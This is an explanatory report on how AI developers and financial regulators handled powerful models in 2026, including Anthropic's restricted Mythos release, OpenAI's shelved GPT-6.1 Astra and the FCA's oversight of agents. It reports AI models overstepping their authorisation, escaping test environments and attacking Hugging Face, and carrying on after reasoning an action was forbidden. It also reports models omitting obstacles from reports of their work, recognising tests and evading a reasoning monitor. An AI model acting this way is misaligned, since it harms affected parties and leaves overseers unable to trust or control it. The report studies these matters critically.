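Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, gives the company's reasons. Anthropic had found that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software security flaws. Over a few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had survived for 27 years. Another had been in a piece of video software for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

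Anthropic attributes this ability to the model's general skill at writing code and carrying out long tasks, so a developer cannot easily sell the useful part of such a model without the dangerous part. The company said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less capable model. It still published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks, the first it had published for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

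Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells AI and so has some reason to describe its product as extraordinarily powerful. But the makers of OpenBSD and the video software have since fixed the flaws, so they evidently accepted that they were real. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the chosen users, thought the risks were credible and called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

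### How Anthropic chose the recipients

Project Glasswing was a restricted release, in which a developer gives a model only to selected users or offers only some of its capabilities. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and one bank, JPMorganChase. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which the announcement did not name. All the recipients were to use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, an average of nearly $2 million per organisation.

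On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The common criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

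This criterion favours large suppliers over small firms that may be easier to attack. A regional bank with 200,000 customers would not qualify, although its payment software supplier might. Open-source maintainers could apply for access, but neither announcement describes how a bank could apply or appeal if Anthropic left it out.

### What the Treasury and the Federal Reserve told the banks

Also on 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend. Regulators consider all the invited banks important to the stability of the financial system.

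The meeting was meant to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. This account and the one in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, a Reuters report published by RTÉ, both come from unnamed people. Neither describes an order to use or avoid the model. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the officials were worried about the financial system. These sources also said the meeting was unrelated to the government's separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

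Three days later, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, was asked publicly about the meeting and said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the restriction as its own choice and mentioned only continuing discussions with the government. Both descriptions may be partly true, since one of Reuters' sources said the company had briefed senior officials before the announcement. The difference matters because a company can lift a voluntary restriction on its own.

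### A threat to banks and a tool for them

Attackers and defenders use such a model in the same way until the last step, when the attacker writes an attack and the defender writes a repair. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model found a browser flaw that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The bank could not have repaired the browser itself, so it depended on the browser's maker getting access to the model, or at least to the findings, before a thief did.

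JPMorganChase could also scan its own code. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each, but Anthropic's figures do not list the bank's findings separately. *Project Glasswing*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes one partner who valued the chance to evaluate such tools "on our own terms".

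Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. If a bank's security team can verify and repair ten flaws a week, 200 flaws will take it 20 weeks. At four a week, they will take nearly a year. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A bank working at the slower rate might still be repairing those flaws when attackers got a similar model.

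Rushing repairs is risky for a bank because each one changes a live system. Knight Capital's losses, for example, began with a software update that missed one server. The bank also has to decide what the model can access while it searches for flaws. Scanning a copy of the code on an isolated computer can do little damage, but a test on the live payment system could interrupt customers' payments.

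### Did the chosen firms gain an unfair advantage?

Several launch partners compete with each other. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to other companies. The website Tech Jacks Solutions asked who governs a coalition of commercial rivals. The advantage of membership is clear among banks. JPMorganChase could search its systems with the strongest model available, while Citigroup, whose chief executive had just heard a warning about that model, was not on the published list.

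The best reply is that many of the benefits reach banks without access to the model, since a repair to Linux or a web browser protects every bank that uses the software. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, asked partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

That deals with the objection for shared software, but not for a bank's own code. If the model finds a flaw in JPMorganChase's payment system, the repair protects only JPMorganChase and its customers, and thieves may turn to a bank that is easier to rob. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by offering access to all the systemically important banks at once, perhaps from a list their supervisors drew up.

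Wider access also adds risk, because each new organisation is another place where the model could leak or a dishonest employee could misuse it. If each has a 1% chance of such a failure in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Nobody knows the true figure, but because the risk grows with each organisation, a developer might start with a short list even if outsiders find it unfair.

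### How access widened

| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive security |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | The same model |
| 9 June | The public | Claude Fable 5, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted |
| 6 October | Security teams that qualify for one of three tiers | Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocks on security work |

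On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. But a week later it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the first model of that class for general use. Fable 5's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it or asking it about sensitive biology.

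The two statements may be compatible. Anthropic had said it needed safeguards precise enough to separate helpful security work from harmful work. Fable 5 seems to avoid the need for that precision by blocking much security work for ordinary users and leaving it to Mythos 5. This disadvantages legitimate security staff at firms outside the programme, including small banks, at least until they qualify for one of the October tiers.

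### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its coming flagship model had reached the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. An update, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the plan.

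Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision on the record, saying the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not name the evaluations.

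Press accounts also say, without naming a source, that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, and that it tried to use outside tools when doing so was unsafe. These claims fit what Jain said, but nobody has published how often the model did either, or how serious the cases were. A bank therefore could not tell from them whether the model would have been safe to use for, say, summarising company reports.

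Jain also described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Persistence is useful, but it can lead an agent to work around rules as well as other obstacles. An agent that has to buy £3 million of shares by the close, with a daily limit of £2 million, should stop and report the problem, but a more persistent agent may look for another account to get around the limit. Ling and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they raised their trading agents' targets above what lawful trades could achieve.

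Some reports link the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot during a training run. OpenAI said this was a different model. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. A trading firm could not accept a response that slow, given what Knight lost in 45 minutes. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

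### Two tests that ranked the models in opposite order

OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model" only 25 days before the Journal's report. Part of its evidence was a new test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a different test. It measured how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack, in which someone corrupts software that other people will install, without permission to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* give the results:

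| Model | OpenAI's test: went beyond the target | AISI's test: completed an unauthorised attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The newer model was far safer on OpenAI's test but far more dangerous on AISI's. The attacks in AISI's test were all simulated, the model may have realised this, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. But in some runs the model kept attacking after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds, and it sometimes reasoned that an action was forbidden and then took it anyway.

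OpenAI designed its test with the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face in mind, in which OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment. A test built around one incident can show that a developer has fixed that fault, but may reveal little about related ones. A bank's validators face the same risk if they test an agent only against the bank's last accident. Neither result is for GPT-6.1 Astra, but together they make it less surprising that OpenAI praised one version in early September and rejected the next later that month.

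### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the model as an example of one held back to meet safety standards. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

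OpenAI disclosed faults in the new version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some experiments it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that early versions were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass their rules. OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses and said it was investigating the omissions.

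Poor reporting of its own work was one of Jain's two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have released a model with a milder form of the same fault in GPT-6.2. That may have been the right decision, because GPT-6.2 is being compared with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, and it may report its work much better than the version OpenAI rejected. But without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI improved the model or lowered its standard. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to release something, as it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from listing its shares.

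A bank that buys the model should plan for the omissions. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI intends it for complex professional work such as building financial models. Suppose a fund asks the model to value 40 holdings, and it cannot find a current price for three. If it uses last month's prices without reporting it, the total looks complete and nobody knows to check. A separate program that lists the date of every price would reveal the old prices without relying on the model's report.

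OpenAI also tightened the limits on security work, and admits that GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks. A bank's security team could reasonably keep using GPT-6 Astra for that work while other teams move to the newer model.

### Who decides on a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches High in a field such as cybersecurity, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still applied both thresholds to GPT-6.2 that November.

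GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on how it tended to behave, which staff judged against a standard separate from the two thresholds. The public has only Jain's general description of that standard. Neither threshold explains the decision, because both measure what a model can do, and OpenAI had already released a Critical model with extra safeguards.

OpenAI tests its own models and publishes much of its assessment as a system card. The card for GPT-6 Astra also covers tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, which carried out the insider-trading experiment on GPT-4. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends safeguards. Management can accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company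 had addressed safety concerns.

The advisory group meets a bank's standard of effective challenge on expertise and standing, but its members help run a company that earns money from releases. The board committee is further from the business. Its usefulness, like that of DeepMind's proposed board, depends on how early it hears of a problem. OpenAI wrote in November that safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That wording leaves unclear which decisions must be reviewed.

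The company now requires a safety review each time a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and from there to the public, much as a cautious fund would widen an agent's scope. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Journal's report, goes further by proposing that developers prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case of the kind that other safety-critical industries use.

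Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 around published risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its announcement of Project Glasswing, Anthropic explained why it withheld Mythos Preview, but not who in the company made the decision, who, if anyone, advised against it, or who could have overruled it.

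Competition weakens any rule that a company can change by itself. OpenAI says its autumn pause was costly, and that it did not know whether rivals applied comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have therefore proposed common standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, explains that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each set level of capability. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce this requirement.

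They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also have been a poor guide to GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model can predict text well and still ignore the limits of its task.

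### What outside evaluators see

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
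| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can study selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, records of interventions and behaviour flagged by monitors. This is much more access than an outside tester gets with a finished product. The team could find out, for example, whether training rewarded a model for finishing tasks that it should have stopped.

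Critics say it still falls well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

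OpenAI may remove confidential material from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. As described, the evaluators can report their findings but have no vote on a release. They also arrived seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public account of that decision still depends on the company and the Journal.

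### Routes for staff who disagree

An employee who thinks a model is unsafe can first object inside the company, as a bank's validator would. At OpenAI, the objection may reach the Safety Advisory Group, but the group's recommendation may never become public if management rejects it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. But the danger has to be catastrophic, which the Act defines as a risk that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a tester feared that a model's incomplete reports would cost a few banks $5 million each, the damage would be far below that threshold.

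The Act also covers reports that a developer has broken the Act itself, for instance by ignoring the safety framework it published to comply. OpenAI's framework for this purpose is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. The company says that its internal practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires. An employee who reports that OpenAI broke one of those extra commitments may therefore have weaker protection than one who reports that it broke the Act. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law, but OpenAI could break one of the extra commitments without violating any law.

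A worried employee might prefer to talk to Apollo's on-site evaluators. Under Apollo's terms, if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another post by thezvi, adds that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

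The company has a fair reason for these terms, since an employee may be mistaken or may reveal trade secrets. But employees with the most damaging information have the most to fear from being identified, and this route offers little anonymity. Like Two Sigma's departing employees, they may find the official routes least useful when their complaint is serious. Former safety researchers at OpenAI consider the conditions unacceptable, according to thezvi.

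### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, the day OpenAI signed the evaluators' agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its model testing, and that in July about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also accuses the company of ignoring or missing earlier signs that agents had escaped their test environment. No court has ruled on these claims.

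The state makes two legal claims. The first is unfair competition, partly because OpenAI allegedly misled the public about how safely it tests its models. The second is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the remedies the state wants, including court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

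According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports the further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The company reported the 80 cases as losses of control, which may range from trivial to serious, though some headlines called them escapes or attacks. The gap between the two numbers may matter more than either one because it bears on whether OpenAI was candid with the public.

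OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes misalignment seriously, has investigated it openly since July and will keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry. The fact that other developers have the same problem is relevant to whether California is treating OpenAI fairly, but it would not excuse a misleading statement if the state can prove OpenAI made one.

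The penalties would be small for OpenAI. Even if a court treated each of the roughly 17,600 actions the state counts in the Hugging Face attack as a violation, the penalties would total $44 million per defendant. A court order on how OpenAI must contain and monitor its tests could cost far more, and would apply before OpenAI decides whether to release a model. One of the two models involved in the attack had not been released to the public, so withholding it had not protected Hugging Face.

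## How outside authorities examine a deployment

California's attorney general sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Financial regulators can also punish a firm after its AI system has done harm, but some can examine the system or keep its provider out of the market beforehand. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) acts both before and after harm, relying on duties that firms already had rather than new rules for AI.

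### The Mills Review and its scale of autonomy

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official about to leave, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, drew on 140 written submissions. It ranks AI systems by what is left for a person to do. The last column here applies that scale to trading.

| Person's role | What the AI does | Mills's example | In trading |
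|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand | Summarises product terms | Summarises a company's accounts |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Compares savings products as the user refines the search | Screens shares with an analyst |
| Consultant | Leads, and asks for guidance | Builds a plan for switching accounts | Drafts a portfolio and asks how much risk to take |
| Approver | Acts once a person signs off key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval | Proposes orders to a trader |
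| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Executes approved actions and logs them | Trades alone under fixed caps |

This scale does not cover the imaginary fund's widest scope, in which the agent sets its own limits, because even when the human is only an observer, a person has set the agent's limits in advance. Mills thinks full autonomy is unlikely to suit the current rules or British public opinion.

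The scale leaves out the amount of money at risk, so an agent that trades £500 and one that trades £50 million can be at the same level. Mills deals with this separately, expecting firms to automate routine, reversible tasks first and to put stronger controls on valuable ones.

As people go from operating AI systems to observing them, the hard questions shift from the accuracy of answers to whether the customer agreed to an action, who is accountable for it and how she gets her money back. Many customers have not thought about these questions. Mills found that about 26% of British adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse after acting on such advice, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

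Mills judged the existing framework sound. The firms and others who responded wanted to know how it applies to AI and did not ask for it to be replaced. He was more worried about harm that no single firm would notice, such as when many agents rely on one model or constantly move customers' savings in search of a better rate, so he wants the FCA to build AI tools that look for patterns across firms. The FCA is acting on six of his seven recommendations. It declined to create a public AI service to help people with their finances and will build on existing work instead.

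The FCA's review covered wholesale markets only where they affect retail customers, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. It therefore largely excluded a hedge fund's trading agent, although the FCA acknowledges that AI is already speeding up trading decisions in wholesale markets.

### Named managers and foreseeable harm

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm assigns each important area of its business to a named executive. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the FCA can take action against an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime applies whether the firm built its AI system or bought it.

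The meaning of "reasonable steps" is less settled for AI agents. When the review began, the law firm Freshfields (2026) listed the level of assurance expected of senior managers among the concerns behind it. Suppose the imaginary fund's head of trading approves an agent that later breaks a position limit. She would have a strong case if she could produce the test results, the list of people allowed to change the limit and a record of the times she had questioned the agent's trades. A supplier's letter stating that the model is safe would help her much less.

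The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and help them pursue their financial goals. As evidence accumulates, firms can foresee more harms. Before 2026, a wealth manager might have been honestly surprised when an agent broke its limits after someone raised its profit target. That excuse has been much weaker since Ling and colleagues published their experiments.

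Both duties work before any harm occurs, but only by giving managers a reason to be careful. They work best where the harm will show up in the firm's own records and can be traced to one person. They do little to stop a hundred funds with similar agents from all selling at once, because each fund's manager may have taken every reasonable step.

### AI Live Testing, from application to results

AI Live Testing lets a firm work with the FCA while the firm checks whether a new AI tool is ready for use. It is for firms about to deploy a model that will interact with consumers or markets, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*. Firms at an earlier stage can use a separate programme, the Supercharged Sandbox.

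Firms apply during a fixed period, and the FCA chooses among them. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. The first, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, started in October 2025. The second began testing in April 2026. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026) lists eight members, including the payments company GoCardless.

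An unofficial monitoring site, *Live Updates*, describes three phases: discovery, validation of the testing framework, and tests of the system itself. It says the tests cover the whole system, including human checks and controls on the model's inputs and outputs. A firm with a payment agent might first set out which bills the agent may pay, then define what counts as a failure, and finally let the agent pay real bills of up to £100 while staff count the mistakes. Testing the model alone would miss a good deal, because controls such as the £100 cap can determine whether the model's mistakes are harmless or ruinous.

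The FCA works with Advai, a British company that specialises in testing AI systems. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* reports that the project examines how firms evaluate, govern and monitor their systems and manage the risks. The regulator should therefore see how a firm reaches its decision as well as what it decides. It may see much less of a model the firm bought. The concerns raised by respondents to the FCA's proposal included the transparency of outside suppliers' models, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*.

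In return, the firm gets tailored guidance from the FCA and Advai, and learns what worries its regulator while the design is still easy to change. Respondents also expected the service to reveal risks earlier and make models easier to explain. But participation is voluntary, so a firm that suspects its system would do badly can stay away.

The FCA has not yet published its evaluation. Linklaters reported that the FCA first planned one for spring 2026, but the FCA (2026) now promises it for the first quarter of 2027, after the second group finishes. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests catch faults that the firms would have missed.

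Even if all eight members of the second group finished without a serious incident, the true failure rate among similar firms could still be as high as 31%, based on the calculation used earlier for a bank's pilot. The group also offers little evidence about trading. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026) lists support for investment decisions, credit score information, agentic payments, money-laundering detection and identity checks, but no agent that trades on its own.

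### What the FCA found in October 2026

The closest thing to results is the set of examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published on 19 October, drawn partly from Live Testing and partly from its ordinary supervision. It had promised them in March after a recommendation from Parliament's Treasury Committee. The examples include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

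The most serious finding in National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) is that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them or to challenge a decision, and adding controls later left gaps. One firm did better by having an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before deployment.

Other faults concerned suppliers. Some firms accepted a vendor's assurances without testing them. One had built a product around a single model and had to redesign the product when the supplier retired that model. If this happened to a trading firm, it might have to either switch off its agent while the agent held open positions or rush a new model through validation.

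Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA also criticised firms for relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerable customers without testing whether the models could do so. Another firm tested AI-written replies to complaints on a sample of consumers before using them, and the consumers found the new wording clearer. That test cost little, and most firms could copy it.

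National Law Review refers to "some firms" without giving numbers, so the findings show possible problems without establishing how common they are. However, the FCA believes that too many firms underinvest in oversight of AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Agentic AI* (2026).

Legal 500 reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said on the same day that firms' duty to report major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. These reports could be more useful than the case studies. Hygentra suffered little damage when its agents' stop-losses stopped working, but a regulator that received reports of such lapses could warn other firms before one of them suffered more serious damage.

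### When an agent's provider needs authorisation

On 24 November the FCA published guidance on agents for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. The Paypers lists payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice as activities that may require authorisation.

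New features can also bring a product under regulation. Suppose an app explains how pension funds work. General information like this is currently unregulated, as the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October. If an update lets the app recommend a particular fund to a customer based on her age and salary, the provider may be giving financial advice. If another update lets the app move her money into the fund, the provider may also be arranging investments or making payments. The provider has to repeat its legal assessment at each step, even if the underlying model stays the same.

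According to Buckingham Capital Consulting, a supplier that sells its technology to a bank can stay outside direct payment regulation as long as it does not provide the regulated service itself. The bank is then responsible for the regulatory duties, so the FCA can oversee the supplier only through the bank's contract with it.

Meta's agent Muse shows how these rules can narrow a system's scope before launch. Meta launched Muse in the UK in the same week that the guidance came out. British users can have it renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online, but unlike the American version it cannot access their bank balances, investments or mortgages. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Meta wants to connect Muse to British banks, but only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences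 it needs. A smaller company with less to lose might have launched every feature at once and waited for the FCA to object.

### What a firm must show about an agent

Regulated firms must demonstrate that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create and what controls can manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations", according to the guidance quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Knight Capital would have failed the requirement on controls because its monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy.

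The firm also has to consider how customers give an agent authority. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA, in separate advice to consumers, lists approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits among the options. These two correspond to Mills's approver and observer, respectively.

The Paypers explains that when a customer brings her own agent, the firm should work out how it will recognise the agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how she can get help if something goes wrong. The firm should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what it might owe if it does. The FCA therefore leaves British banks to decide for themselves whether to accept such payments, a question on which several American banks and Robinhood reached opposite answers.

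The FCA says it will keep assessing these services as they develop, and plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers. But an authorised bank does not normally need the FCA's permission to deploy each new agent. The FCA authorises the firm and holds it responsible for its systems, and may first hear of a particular agent when something goes wrong.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

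The EU's AI Act lists particular uses of AI as high-risk, including two in finance: judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit category. The classification doesn't depend on the amount of money involved. Trading is not on the list, so an agent that trades €500 million of shares is not high-risk under the Act.

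Two facts help explain the difference: the Act's list is mainly about harm to people's safety and rights, and the EU already had separate rules for trading algorithms. But those rules predate language-model agents, and *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, a Reuters report published in The Star in December 2025, found that the Act left unclear how the EU would treat agents in finance.

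The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and complete a formal assessment before putting the system on the market. For credit and insurance systems, the provider does this assessment itself, so no authority approves them in advance.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including credit and insurance, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery.

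### Questions from the American futures regulator

In the United States, bank regulators have left AI agents out of their guidance on models, and FINRA has published observations on the risks they pose. In October 2026 the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, raised questions about registration, liability and how to identify an agent's owner.

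People who are paid to advise others on futures trading generally have to register with the CFTC. If a customer pays $20 a month for a general-purpose assistant and asks it to trade oil futures, it is unclear whether anyone is acting as an adviser. The developer did not design the assistant for futures, and the customer may have written only one sentence of instructions.

Liability is hard to assign for the same reason. Suppose the assistant tries to move the price by placing large orders that it plans to cancel. American law prohibits this practice, known as spoofing, but cases usually depend on what the trader intended. The customer may not know what spoofing is, and the developer may never have seen the orders.

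Settling either question in practice requires identifying the agent's owner. A broker knows whose account an order came from, but one person could run agents through accounts at ten brokers, or rent an agent to a thousand customers. A registration number attached to every order would let the regulator link orders across accounts. It could also help detect many copies of one agent trading together. However, a chair's questions are not binding, and the commission would have to adopt rules to create any obligation.

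### What each authority can do before harm and after it

| Approach | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| FCA authorisation | Keeps unauthorised providers out of regulated services | The FCA can take action against those that entered anyway |
| AI Live Testing | May reveal a fault while few customers are exposed | Lessons for other firms |
| Senior managers' accountability and the Consumer Duty | Give managers a reason to test and limit a system | Fines, bans on individuals, public censure |
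| EU AI Act, for credit and insurance | The provider must assess its system, from December 2027 | Authorities can fine the provider or order a withdrawal |
| The CFTC chair's questions, if they lead to rules | Registration could screen providers | Identifying owners would show whom to pursue |

Britain's advance controls are strongest for companies that are new to finance, like Meta, and weakest for a bank that is already authorised. Most of the FCA's powers to compel such a bank apply after deployment.

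The FCA is trying to shorten the delay. Greenberg Traurig describes an AI agent that will help supervise about 9,000 small firms in wholesale markets, using data that grow by a billion rows a day. The agent may catch manipulation sooner, but it will still examine trades after they take place.

### Existing duties or prior approval

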